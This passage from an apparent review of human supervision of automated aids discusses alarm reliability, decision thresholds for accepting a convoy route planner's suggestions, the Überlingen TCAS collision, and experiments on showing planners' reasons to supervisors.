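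A study by Gérard and Manzey, which Schuler also describes, suggests that misses are more damaging than false alarms. When the share of alerts that were correct fell from 90% to 70%, participants acting as chemical plant operators followed alerts without checking about 25% less often. Their reliance on silence dropped by as much when the share of silences that were correct fell from 98% to 93%. Designers should therefore not assume that supervisors will tolerate misses better than false alarms, and they still have to weigh any such preference against how much each error harms the mission.

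### When people ignore alerts and when they check them

Being able to check an alert greatly reduces the cry-wolf effect. Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with a simulated chemical plant, in which between 10% and 90% of alarms were real. According to Schuler, when participants could not check alarms, most either followed at least 90% of them or ignored at least 90%. They ignored that many only when half the alarms or fewer were real. When participants could look at the underlying data, they ignored far fewer alarms, even if checking took more effort. They ignored alarms again when their other task became more demanding.

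Setting A, at 49%, falls just within the range where some participants ignored nearly every alert. A supervisor who cannot check alerts, or has no time to, may therefore not reach the 85% that A needs. A supervisor who can check them is less likely to ignore them, but will spend time on the false ones.

Schuler combined 22 studies in which people used an imperfect aid while doing another task. On average, participants followed 44% of alerts without checking. This share rose by about 7 percentage points for every 10-point rise in predictive value, while the share they checked fell. In the fitted trends, participants followed more alerts without checking than they checked once predictive value passed about 70%. For silence, the equivalent point was about 60%.

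On this evidence, supervisors would tend to check alerts from setting A and follow those from setting B. But the figures for checking alerts came from only three publications, and the figures for checking during silence came from two. The crossing points are rough averages across different tasks, so a given supervisor may change behaviour at a different point.

### The 70% reliability threshold

Human factors researchers often cite 70% as the reliability an automated aid needs to be better than no aid. The figure comes from a 2007 synthesis by Wickens and Dixon, who compared people's performance with and without a diagnostic aid, using 35 data points from 20 studies. According to Schuler, they found that an aid helped more than it hurt when its reliability was above about 70%, and that people did worse with it than alone when its reliability was lower.

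Reliability accounted for 41% of the variation in the results, and other differences between the studies accounted for the rest. The threshold is the point where the trend line crosses zero, so an individual aid can be useful below it or harmful above it. Wickens and Colcombe put a similar threshold at about 0.75 and added that people may keep depending on an aid below it, even when they would do better to ignore it.

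The eye-tracking experiment shows how much the threshold can vary with workload. When pilots weren't busy, all four groups detected every failure, and those with the two 60% reliable aids responded in 3.0 to 3.4 seconds, compared with 7.2 seconds for pilots with no aid. When pilots were busy, both of these aids led to slower responses and more missed failures than no aid.

A single percentage also combines false alarms with misses and depends on the base rate. On a route where 5% of segments hold a threat, a planner that never raised an alert would be right about 95% of segments, so it would pass the 70% test despite being useless. Designers should not apply the threshold to the predictive value of alerts (the share that are real) either, since that is a different measure. Only 49% of setting A's alerts are real, yet following all of them saves 7,150 minutes compared with having no planner.

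Schuler points out that the synthesis also left out whether people could check the aid's advice. A supervisor who can quickly confirm a threat on camera may benefit from a planner that would harm someone who had to accept or reject its alerts without checking them. Schuler notes that the 70% crossing point for checking alerts is close to the synthesis's threshold, but the crossing point measures when people start to check, so it does not confirm when an aid becomes worth having.

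### Graded alarms

A designer can avoid choosing between many alerts and few by using a graded alarm, which researchers call a likelihood alarm. Its two or more levels indicate how likely the threat is to be real. The planner in the worked convoy example could use both thresholds at once, with a red alert for segments that pass B's threshold and an amber alert for those that pass only A's.

| Over 1,000 segments | Real threats | Safe segments | Share with a real threat |
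|---|---|---|---|
| Red alerts | 35 | 9.5 | 79% |
| Amber alerts | 10 | 38 | 21% |
| No alert | 5 | 902.5 | 0.6% |

Setting A combines red and amber alerts, so the supervisor has to treat every alert as equally likely to be true or false. With two levels, the supervisor can act on red alerts at once and check only the amber ones. If the checks were always right, they would prevent 38 needless detours and save 760 minutes, minus the time spent checking.

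Amber alerts also carry the risk that a busy supervisor will learn to ignore them because most are false. Following all 48 would save 1,800 minutes by avoiding ten real threats, and add 760 minutes of needless detours. A supervisor who follows the red alerts but ignores the amber ones would lose 2,890 minutes, as under setting B. Training would have to make clear that an amber alert is probably false, but that ignoring amber alerts loses more time than following them.

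In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey compared graded alarms with ordinary on/off alarms. They started from the premise that ordinary alarms produce many false alarms, so operators either ignore them, which reduces safety, or check every one, which reduces productivity. Participants did two tasks at once, and the researchers tested both kinds of alarm with and without participants being able to check the underlying data. Schuler lists the experiment among several in which people used an aid more appropriately when they had information about how likely it was to be right.

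In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey varied the alarms' reliability and kept the system's other properties constant. Participants' perceptions predicted how often they responded. The researchers also note that recent work had failed to confirm the common assumption that a system's reliability affects people's behaviour through trust. If perceived reliability can affect responses directly, a designer may be able to improve those responses by labelling alerts accurately, without first changing supervisors' trust in the planner.

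Results from other experiments are mixed. In an early study by Sorkin and colleagues, six students completed about 8,000 trials with either ordinary alarms or alarms with four levels. The graded alarms helped only when the students' main task was difficult. Fletcher and colleagues tested a graded alarm on a radar task in 2017. It did not make participants better at telling enemy submarines from other objects, though it changed how readily they reported an enemy submarine and where they looked. Colcombe found that graded alerts did not offset the harm that a low threshold did to performance on other tasks.

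People may also make poor use of the extra information. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes an experiment in which an aid gave participants a yes-or-no judgement and an estimate of its certainty. The aid's sensitivity was 3, about the same as that of the planner in the worked convoy example. The participants still performed little better than the least efficient models of how a person might combine the aid's judgement with their own, and they used the aid's help much less efficiently than people working in pairs use each other's help.

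## Deciding whether to accept, reject or check a suggestion

Whether a detour is worth taking depends on how likely the alert is to be real, what the convoy gains if the suggestion is right, and what it loses if the suggestion is wrong. Doctors have worked out a rule for a similar choice, whether to treat a patient before the diagnosis is certain, and that rule also applies to routes.

### The acceptance threshold

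Let p be the probability that the suggestion is right. B is the benefit of following a right suggestion and L is the loss from following a wrong one, both compared with rejecting it. Accepting then gains, on average:

p × B − (1 − p) × L

Rejecting gains nothing, so the supervisor should accept when this figure is above zero. Solving for p gives the acceptance threshold:

p > L / (L + B)

In the convoy example, a needless detour loses 20 minutes and a detour around a real threat saves 180, so following an alert saves time on average if the probability that it's real is above 20 / (20 + 180), or 10%. Under setting A, 48.6% of alerts are real. Following one saves 0.486 × 180 − 0.514 × 20, or about 77 minutes on average, even though the alert is slightly more likely to be false than real.

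The threshold should be 50% only when the loss and the benefit are equal. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives examples of a low and a high threshold. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly. They want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion, because the treatment itself does serious harm. Likewise, accepting a detour over a weak bridge would require much stronger evidence than accepting one over a good road.

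### Adding a report that the road is clear

Suppose that after the alert, a patrol near the flagged segment reports that the road is clear. Patrols sometimes miss hidden attackers. In this example, they report "clear" for 90% of safe segments and 9% of segments with a threat, so the report is ten times as likely when the segment is safe.

The easiest way to combine the report with the alert is to use odds, which are the probability of a threat divided by the probability of no threat. Bayes' rule then takes one multiplication:

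odds after the report = odds before × P("clear" | threat) / P("clear" | no threat)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio of the report, here 0.09 / 0.90, or 0.1.

| Step | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Real and false alerts per 1,000 segments | 45 and 47.5 | 35 and 9.5 |
| Odds of a threat after the alert | 0.95 | 3.68 |
| Odds after the "clear" report (× 0.1) | 0.095 | 0.368 |
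| Probability of a threat, odds / (1 + odds) | 9% | 27% |
| Decision at a threshold of 10% | Reject | Accept |

The same radio message should therefore lead to opposite decisions under the two settings. Setting B raises an alert only on stronger evidence, and one "clear" report doesn't outweigh that evidence. A supervisor who doesn't know which setting the planner uses cannot tell which decision is correct.

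Under setting A the choice is close, because accepting the detour after the "clear" report would lose less than three minutes on average. If the report were only eight times as likely on a safe road as on a threatened one, rather than ten, the probability of a threat would be just under 11% and the supervisor should take the detour. Under setting B, rejecting the detour would lose about 34 minutes on average.

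### What a check is worth before it is made

Waiting for the patrol's report takes time, so it is worthwhile only if the report could change the supervisor's decision about the suggested route. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* applies the same principle to medical tests, which are useful only if the result is likely to influence how doctors manage the patient.

Under setting A, the planner raises 92.5 alerts per 1,000 segments, of which 47.5 are false. A supervisor who cannot check them should follow them all. A perfect check would prevent the needless detours and save 950 minutes, or about 10 minutes per alert, so the convoy should wait no longer than that for each check.

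The patrol's report saves much less time. It would be "clear" for 42.75 of the false alerts, and rejecting those detours would save 855 minutes. But it would also be "clear" for 4.05 of the real threats, and driving into them would lose 729 minutes. The net saving is 126 minutes, or about 1.4 minutes per alert. Although the report is correct about nine times out of ten, a convoy that halted for five minutes to get it would lose more time than it saved.

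The next table repeats the calculation for the other kinds of alert, including both levels of the graded alarm. Red alerts are the ones that setting B would also raise.

| Alert | Chance that the threat is real | Chance after "clear" | Longest worthwhile wait for the patrol | Longest worthwhile wait for a perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 49% | 9% | 1.4 min | 10.3 min |
| Setting B, or red | 79% | 27% | 0 min | 4.3 min |
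| Amber | 21% | 3% | 10.9 min | 15.8 min |

For a red alert, the supervisor should take the detour whatever the patrol reports, so there is no reason to wait for the report. For an amber alert, the supervisor should be willing to wait almost 11 minutes for it.

Pauker and Kassirer (1980) set out this pattern for medical tests in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*. They replaced the single threshold for treatment with two. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat above the upper one, and test only in between. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that both thresholds follow from the original single threshold and the test's likelihood ratios.

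If the patrol's report took no time, it would be worth having when the probability of a threat was between about 1% and 53%. If the convoy had to wait five minutes for it, the range would shrink to between about 4% and 38%. After an alert under setting A, the probability of a threat is 49%, so the report would be worth having if it took no time but not if it took five minutes.

These waits are based on the assumption that a minute of waiting is as harmful as a minute of detour. A convoy that halts in the open may be in more danger than one that keeps moving, in which case even a short wait can be too long. If the junction is still ten minutes away, the supervisor can call the patrol while driving and lose only some attention to other tasks.

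### Evidence the planner has already used

Multiplying the odds by 0.1 is correct only if the patrol's report and the alert are independent given the true state of the road. On a safe road, for example, a false alarm must not make a "clear" report any more or less likely.

This fails if the planner receives the patrol's reports too. If the planner has already combined the "clear" report with its sensor data and raised the alert anyway, a supervisor who lowers the odds because of the report counts it twice, and may reject a detour that the planner proposed on strong evidence. The supervisor instead needs to know how often alerts are real when the planner raises them despite a "clear" report. Testers can measure that share directly if they record which reports the planner had.

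Repeated messages cause the same error. Under setting B, one "clear" report leaves a 27% chance of a threat, and the supervisor should accept the detour. If command then relays the same patrol's observation, a supervisor who mistakes it for a separate report will multiply by 0.1 again, conclude that the probability is below 4%, and reject the detour. The chance of a threat is still 27%, because nobody has looked at the road a second time.

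A supervisor can also become too confident in an alert by counting the same evidence twice. If the planner flags a segment because of an ambush report that the supervisor has also read, the two agree because they share a source. The supervisor can discover this only if the display shows which reports the planner used and when they arrived.

### Questions to ask about a suggestion

Few supervisors will calculate odds while a suggestion is waiting, but someone can do the arithmetic before the mission so that the supervisor only has to answer a few questions about the case at hand.

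The best reason to depart from a suggestion is having information that the planner lacks. A patrol's voice report, a change in the commander's priorities or a bridge closure that morning may be missing from its data. A general feeling that the alert is wrong is a much weaker reason to override, and rereading the map the planner has already used adds little. Even new information has to be strong enough to bring the probability below the threshold.

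*Is the planner working outside the conditions in which it was tested?* If so, the 49% predictive value may no longer hold, and the supervisor can ask how far it would have to fall to change the decision. If threats are as common as before and the planner still detects 90% of them, false alarms would have to rise from 5% to about 43% of safe segments before the predictive value fell to the 10% threshold. The supervisor would probably notice this, because the planner would be flagging nearly half the road. A fall in the base rate is harder to notice. If the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, the predictive value would reach 10% when only about 0.6% of segments held a threat. If threats were rarer still, the supervisor should ignore the planner's alerts unless other evidence supported them.

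The decision also depends on how safe the alternative route is. The worked convoy example assumes that detours are safe. If a detour has probability q of a threat that would also cost 180 minutes, the threshold for accepting it rises to 0.10 + 0.9q. For a detour of four unwatched segments, each with the base rate of 5%, the chance of at least one threat is about 19%, which puts the threshold at about 27%. Accepting the detour is then almost a toss-up when a "clear" report has followed an alert under setting B. If the planner has watched the same four segments under setting B and raised no alert, the chance of a threat there is about 6% and the threshold is about 16%, so the supervisor should accept the detour.

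*Can I reverse the choice?* If the convoy can turn back when better information arrives, a needless detour may waste only 5 minutes, and the threshold drops below 3%. If the detour is a narrow track where heavy vehicles cannot turn, a needless detour might waste an hour, and the threshold rises to 25%. Rejecting a detour can also be reversible if there is another junction before the threat.

The supervisor should check a suggestion only if there is time and the result could change their decision. If a check would take too long, they should still apply the threshold to what they already know, and not reject the suggestion just because they could not check it. In the convoy example, that means taking the detour.

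### When overriding makes the result worse

The threshold can also be used to judge a supervisor's overrides. In the worked convoy, overriding a false alert saves 20 minutes and overriding a real one loses 180, so overriding saves time overall only if more than 90% of the overridden alerts are false. A supervisor who overrides 100 alerts, 80 of which are false, saves 1,600 minutes but loses 3,600. The convoy would have done better if the supervisor had accepted all 100 detours.

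Experiments suggest that people often fail to improve on a machine that is better than they are. According to its abstract on The Living Library, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Combining the two improved results when people were better than the AI, but worsened them when the AI was better.

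Most of those studies used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes language models, using almost entirely new studies. The October 2026 release contains 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But they again did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, this time by 0.35 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

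The second result rests on only 54 experiments that also tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to a shortfall of 0.20 when the researchers leave out eight outliers. AI agents chose the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage as what they call a sanity check. The combination was also held to a demanding standard, because it was compared with whichever side scored higher, and the higher of two measured scores is partly luck. The results varied widely between experiments, and the tasks included creative work as well as decisions, so the averages cannot predict how much a convoy would lose.

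When a supervisor can only accept or reject suggestions, accepting all of them gives the same routes as the planner working alone. If the supervised convoy does worse than the planner alone, the supervisor's overrides must have done more harm than good, apart from any time lost in deciding. If the supervisor is the better judge and the convoy does worse than the supervisor would have done alone, the loss comes from wrong suggestions that the supervisor accepted. Telling these cases apart requires scoring the planner alone, the supervisor alone and the two together on the same journeys.

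*AutoAnalysis* also found better results where people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks. The finding is exploratory, and other features of those experiments may explain it. It is consistent with the argument that supervisors should look for information the planner lacks, such as a changed order, instead of redoing its assessment with less data and time.

### A fixed rule to follow the machine

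In collision avoidance, aviation authorities have largely taken the decision away from pilots. Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which detects nearby aircraft independently of air traffic control. It first alerts the crew to traffic and then, if a collision threatens, issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or otherwise change vertical speed. When both aircraft carry TCAS, their advisories are complementary, so one crew climbs while the other descends.

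On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. The *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigation bureau, reconstructs the last minute:

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces traffic | TCAS announces traffic |
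| 43 | The controller begins an instruction to descend quickly | |
| 36 | The crew begins to descend; TCAS advises a climb | TCAS advises a descent |
| 34 | | The crew begins to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 8 | TCAS advises a faster climb | |

The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official function on that flight, pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft kept descending until they collided, killing all 71 people on board.

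The crew had conflicting instructions from TCAS and the controller, and assumed the controller was better informed. He was working alone at two workstations while technicians worked on the radar system, and he had no visual conflict warning. He didn't know what TCAS had advised either crew, and he told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was to their right when it was on their left. The crew did have information that TCAS lacked, as the questions above require, but it was worse than what TCAS had.

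The rules were little help to the crew, as the BFU found the international regulations and the manuals based on them incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual described air traffic control as having the highest priority in avoiding collisions. In October 2002, the BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) require pilots to follow resolution advisories regardless of any contrary instruction from a controller. In 2004, the BFU added that pilots should never manoeuvre opposite to an advisory. According to OPSGROUP, a site for flight crews and operators, ICAO's later rule is that the crew must follow the advisory unless something more dangerous, such as terrain or a stall, threatens the aircraft.

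A fixed rule suits this situation for two reasons besides the threshold. The crews have only half a minute, which is too short to investigate which instruction is better. More importantly, the right manoeuvre for each crew depends on what the other does, and neither can predict that if both use their own judgement. The Boeing's crew followed its advisory, and the manoeuvre would have worked if the Tupolev's crew had followed theirs. A route planner that directs several convoys through the same narrow roads would create a similar dependence, since a supervisor who rejects one detour may send a convoy into the path of another. The case for a fixed rule is much weaker for a single convoy with time to call a patrol.

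A clear rule has not produced full compliance. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined radar data for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, from more than nine million flight hours over 12 months, ending by mid-2020. The data contained 1,176 initial advisories that lasted long enough to assess. Pilots followed only 38% of them, according to Drozdowski and Michalski's article on the same research, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA*. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA, adds that 34% of aircraft manoeuvred in the opposite direction.

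Part of this shortfall comes from the scoring. The stricter of the study's two methods can assess an aircraft eight seconds after the advisory. By then, a pilot in level flight who takes the expected five seconds to react and descends at the expected acceleration will still be slightly short of the required speed. Compliance improved markedly when the researchers assessed aircraft after 12 seconds, but pilots still flew almost a third of the advisories incorrectly. They complied least with orders to climb or descend. FlightGlobal reports that compliance with these never exceeded 30% and that opposite reactions reached 22%, even with a margin that the analysis called generous.

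Radar can't show why pilots didn't follow an advisory. In a survey of 3,800 pilots by EUROCONTROL and the airline association IATA, pilots had not followed 15% of advisories. The main reason, at 45%, was that they had seen the other aircraft. Seeing it gives a pilot evidence that TCAS lacks, but may not justify an override. The pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft or misjudge its path, and can't see which way its crew is about to turn.

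Michalski and Drozdowski found that aircraft passed each other with more vertical distance when pilots followed the advisories correctly than when they did not. This supports the rule, although EUROCONTROL acknowledges that the study was not well suited to measuring directly how much safety suffers. One response is to make advisories easier to follow. Airbus offers a function that does this using the autopilot and the flight director, a display that guides the pilot's control movements.

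### When the probabilities or losses are unknown

A convoy supervisor rarely has figures as firm as those in the worked example, but a range is often enough. In the invented test, the planner's true reliability in towns with old threat reports could be anywhere between about 12% and 74%. If the acceptance threshold is 10%, the whole range is above it, so the supervisor should accept the suggestion, and a more precise estimate would not change that decision. If the threshold is 25%, the true reliability could be above or below it, so a check or a larger test becomes worthwhile.

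Losses can be harder to estimate than probabilities. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* finds no consensus on the best way to determine a treatment threshold, even though medical researchers have worked on the problem for decades. The threshold depends on how ill the patient is and how much weight the doctor and patient give each outcome. Researchers have therefore also tried to derive thresholds from doctors' intuitive weighing of benefits and harms, without putting a number on each outcome.

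A commander can do something similar before the mission by stating how many needless detours they would accept to avoid one real threat. An answer of nine gives a threshold of 1 / (1 + 9), or a 10% probability of a threat. If the staff give answers between three and thirty, the threshold lies between 25% and about 3%. An alert at 49% is above that whole range, so the staff can agree on the detour despite their different values. An alert under setting A followed by a "clear" report, at 9%, falls inside the range. The decision then depends on whose answer is used, so the supervisor should have the commander's in advance.

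The rule also uses averages, which suit choices that recur hundreds of times. A commander with one convoy and irreplaceable cargo may care more about the worst outcome than about average delay. Raising B to reflect the cargo's value partly accounts for this concern, but only if the commander can say what the cargo is worth.

If the supervisor takes every detour, an enemy watching the convoy can plant a false report about the main road and wait on the alternative. The probability that a detour is safe then depends on the supervisor's habits, and past test results will overstate it. A fixed rule to follow the machine is therefore dangerous for a convoy in a way that it isn't for airliners, whose crews are all trying to avoid each other.

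Some losses can't be compared on an agreed scale. A detour through a village may protect the convoy by putting the residents at risk, and travel time can't determine how much of that risk is acceptable. The supervisor can still compare the routes on each kind of loss separately. If one route is at least as good on all of them and better on at least one, the supervisor can choose it without a common scale. Otherwise, someone with the authority to make the trade-off has to decide how much of one loss to accept to reduce another, preferably before the convoy leaves.

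## Showing the supervisor the planner's reasons

Designers can display the planner's goal and the outcome it predicts, along with the reports a suggestion is based on. Researchers call this information "transparency". It is meant to help the supervisor judge each suggestion by the evidence for it.

Explanations take time to read, and a good explanation can make a bad suggestion more convincing. Experiments with uncrewed vehicles suggest that seeing the reasons for a suggestion helps people accept it when it is right more than it helps them reject it when it is wrong, although the first RoboLeader experiment had the opposite result.

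### Three levels of transparency

In 2014, Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. The model has three levels of information, one to support each of these. The sample messages in the table are invented.

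| Level | What it tells the supervisor | Sample message |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and actions | What the planner is trying to do | "Turn onto the eastern road at the next junction. Aim: avoid a possible threat with the least delay." |
| 2. Reasons | Why it proposes this | "Patrol reported a possible roadside bomb on the main road at 13:10." |
| 3. Expected outcomes | What should happen if the convoy follows the suggestion | "Arrival 20 minutes later than planned. Nobody has checked the last 3 km of the eastern road." |

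Each level can expose a different kind of error. If the commander cares more about staying out of sight than about delay, the supervisor can see the mismatch in the stated aim. If engineers cleared the bomb at 13:30, the supervisor can see from the stated reason which report is out of date. The expected outcome may show that the detour is worse than the threat, for example if the convoy would arrive too late. The third level also covers the planner's uncertainty, including any stated probability that the planner is right.

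Researchers haven't agreed on a definition of transparency. Wright and colleagues note that some treat it as a feature of the system and others as the operator's understanding of the system. An experiment can control only what the display shows, and a participant may not understand a displayed reason or even read it. The levels of transparency are also broad, so "high transparency" displays in two studies may include quite different facts.

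### RoboLeader with and without reasons

The RoboLeader experiments focused on the second level, the planner's reasons. In the first experiment, Wright and colleagues randomly assigned the 60 participants to three groups of 20. The first group saw only that RoboLeader recommended a change of route. The second also saw the reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. The third saw the recommendation, the reason and how old the information was.

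| Experiment 1 | No reasons | Reasons | Reasons and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right suggestions rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Correct decisions, out of 18 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Participants who accepted no wrong suggestions | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Participants who accepted all six | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust rating, from 12 to 84 | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

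Participants who saw only the reasons rejected 81% of wrong suggestions, significantly more than the 46% rejected by those who saw no reasons (p = 0.001) and the 56% rejected by those who also saw the report's age (p = 0.016). The groups differed slightly in how often they rejected correct suggestions, but not significantly. Participants who saw only the reasons also made more correct decisions overall than those who saw none, but this difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

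People shown the reasons improved mostly because they were better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. They rejected 9% of right suggestions, compared with 7% in the group without reasons. If they had only become more suspicious, they would have rejected many more right suggestions.

Even so, the improvement might not help every convoy. With the losses in the worked convoy example, accepting 2.11 fewer wrong suggestions would save about 42 minutes per participant, but rejecting 0.25 more right ones would lose 45. The experiment was too small to show whether the extra wrong rejections were due to chance, but a designer judging a display still needs to consider wrong rejections as well as correct ones.

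All three groups could have found the right route from the map and the messages, so the reason probably helped by directing their attention. A participant who knows that RoboLeader recommends a detour because of a possible bomb can look for a message about the bomb, while one who sees only the detour has to work out why. Participants who did well on a test of mentally rotating cubes were better able to use this help. They made more correct decisions than the rest in the group with reasons, but not in the other two groups.

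Showing the planner's reasons did not noticeably slow participants down. They took about 7.6 seconds per decision without reasons, 7.5 with reasons and 8.1 when they also saw the report's age, but these differences were not significant. The three groups spotted similar numbers of hostile figures on the cameras, and the group shown reasons raised fewer false alarms there than the group shown none.

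### Why the age of the report did not help

Participants who saw the report's age accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions as those who saw only the reason. Wright and colleagues think the age information was ambiguous. Participants knew the number showed when RoboLeader had received its information, but nobody had told them how to use it. The researchers suggest that participants deferred to RoboLeader when they couldn't tell whether an old report was a reason to doubt the detour.

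Wright and colleagues also say the extra information may have overloaded participants. This explanation fits the results less well, because the message contained only one more number, and participants who saw it reported less time pressure and frustration than those who saw only the reason. They also did better on questions about objects and people around the convoy. Wright and colleagues suspect that these participants had shifted their attention from the route decisions to their surroundings. The experiment didn't test either explanation directly, as it could have by teaching some participants what to do with an old report.

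The group with reasons made the best decisions but gave the lowest trust ratings. Its trust ratings differed significantly only from those of the group that saw the report's age, and the type of message had no significant overall effect on trust. The group with reasons also rated RoboLeader significantly less usable than either of the other groups did. Wright and colleagues infer that the reasons made participants more critical of it. A designer who picked the display with the highest trust rating would have chosen the one with the report's age.

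### When participants could see both routes

In the second experiment, 60 new participants saw map icons for hazards on both the original road and the detour. RoboLeader's reasons were longer because they covered every icon and included the weight of each hazard. In one message, RoboLeader gave a possible bomb a high weight, a possible sniper a medium weight and dense fog a low weight. The third group again saw how old each report was.

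| Experiment 2 | No reasons | Reasons | Reasons and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Right suggestions rejected, out of 12 | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Correct decisions, out of 18 | 13.2 | 13.3 | 13.4 |
| Average decision time | 10.9 s | 12.5 s | 12.5 s |
| Trust rating, from 12 to 84 | 51.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |

None of these differences was significant. Participants who weren't shown reasons accepted only one wrong suggestion on average, so there was little room for reasons to reduce that error. Reasons had plenty of room to reduce wrong rejections but didn't do so significantly. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit.

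Showing the report's age again seemed to do more harm than good. Participants who saw it found about 40 hostile figures on the cameras, compared with 48 for those who saw only the reasons (p = 0.052). They also accepted slightly more wrong suggestions, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

The number of wrong rejections is more worrying. Across all groups, participants accepted about 93% of right suggestions in the first experiment but only about 70% in the second. They also rejected more of the wrong ones, 81% compared with 61%. In the second experiment, they made about 13 correct decisions out of 18, hardly better than the 12 they would have made by accepting everything. With the losses in the worked convoy example, the group without reasons would lose about 218 minutes to errors in the first experiment and 695 in the second.

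Showing both routes may not be the only cause of this difference. The two experiments had different participants, and those in the first could assume that the detour was at least as safe as the original road, so they only had to decide whether the original road was clear. Participants in the second had to compare the hazards on the two roads, which is harder but closer to a real supervisor's task. The results suggest that extra information can make people more willing to overrule a planner without making them better at judging when to do it.

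Individual differences mattered more in this experiment. Participants with a larger working memory accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Those who scored low on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation rejected more wrong suggestions when the planner showed its reasons, and rejected fewer right ones overall. The questionnaire did not predict correct rejections in the first experiment, so it would be premature to select supervisors by their scores on it.

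### Explanations in uncrewed-vehicle tasks

According to Wright and colleagues, an earlier study by Mercado and colleagues also found that access to an agent's reasoning improved performance without increasing response time or overall workload. Researchers at the University of Western Australia have since studied the question in experiments where participants choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send to a search area.

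A program called the Recommender proposes one vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B. The better choice depends on how long each vehicle would take, how much fuel it would use and how easily others could discover it. The importance of each factor varies by mission, and conditions along the way, such as a thunderstorm, can change a vehicle's scores on these factors. The Recommender sometimes leaves out one of these conditions or miscalculates its effect.

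Suppose a storm adds 14 minutes to a drone's journey, but the Recommender counts only 10. If the display shows only the final travel time, the participant has to redo the calculation to find the mistake. A more transparent display also shows the storm and the 10 minutes added for it, which the participant can compare with the 14 minutes on the map. If the Recommender left out the storm, the storm symbol is missing from the displayed calculation.

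*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) compared these two kinds of display in an experiment with 193 participants, who each completed 120 missions. Both displays showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each factor, but only the high-transparency display showed how it had calculated the scores. The Recommender was 65% reliable for half the participants and 90% reliable for the rest. Participants knew roughly how reliable it was but not the exact figure.

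Participants had to choose a plan and judge whether the Recommender's information was accurate. When Plan A was right, they got both answers right 94% of the time with the high-transparency display and 88% with the less transparent one. An unreliable Recommender worsened results with the less transparent display but made little difference with the high-transparency one. Participants also decided faster with the high-transparency display, in 13.5 seconds instead of 18.0, and reported a lower workload. Gegoff and colleagues attribute this to the display's symbols and graphs, since most other studies had used text.

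They conclude that transparency prevented the disuse that an unreliable planner tends to cause. Their scoring makes that conclusion less certain. A participant who accepted the right plan but misjudged the Recommender's information counted as having failed, even though they sent the right vehicle. A display that shows the calculation makes the information easier to judge, so some of the improvement may have come from participants judging the information better, not from accepting more right plans.

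When Plan A was wrong, the high-transparency display gave no overall advantage. With it, participants rejected 76% of wrong plans from the unreliable Recommender but only 65% from the reliable one. With the less transparent display, participants rejected 67% of the reliable Recommender's wrong plans. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people examine the reasons less closely when a planner has usually been right. The evidence for this is modest, because the effect of reliability did not differ significantly between the two displays.

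Participants trusted the reliable Recommender more than the unreliable one, rating their trust at an average of 3.1 out of 5 compared with 2.3. Showing how it had calculated the scores made no significant difference to their trust. Earlier experiments that varied both reliability and transparency had mixed results. Gegoff and colleagues report that in one, with a simulated swarm of uncrewed vehicles, transparency improved both trust and decisions at either level of reliability. In another, with a robot accompanying a squad of soldiers, the only effect was that participants trusted a more reliable robot more.

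### Letting supervisors choose how much to see

People might pay more attention to reasons if they could ask for them when they want them. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, using the same kind of vehicle task. The Recommender was 80% reliable, and there were 73 students in the first experiment and 88 in the second. Each student used a basic display, a detailed display, and a setup that let them choose the detailed display for each mission.

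Students asked for more detail on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, even though it appeared without delay and added little clutter. About 16% of students in the first experiment and 24% in the second never asked for it. Students asked for it more often on missions they considered difficult, but not significantly more often on missions labelled high-risk, where a wrong choice took more off their bonus.

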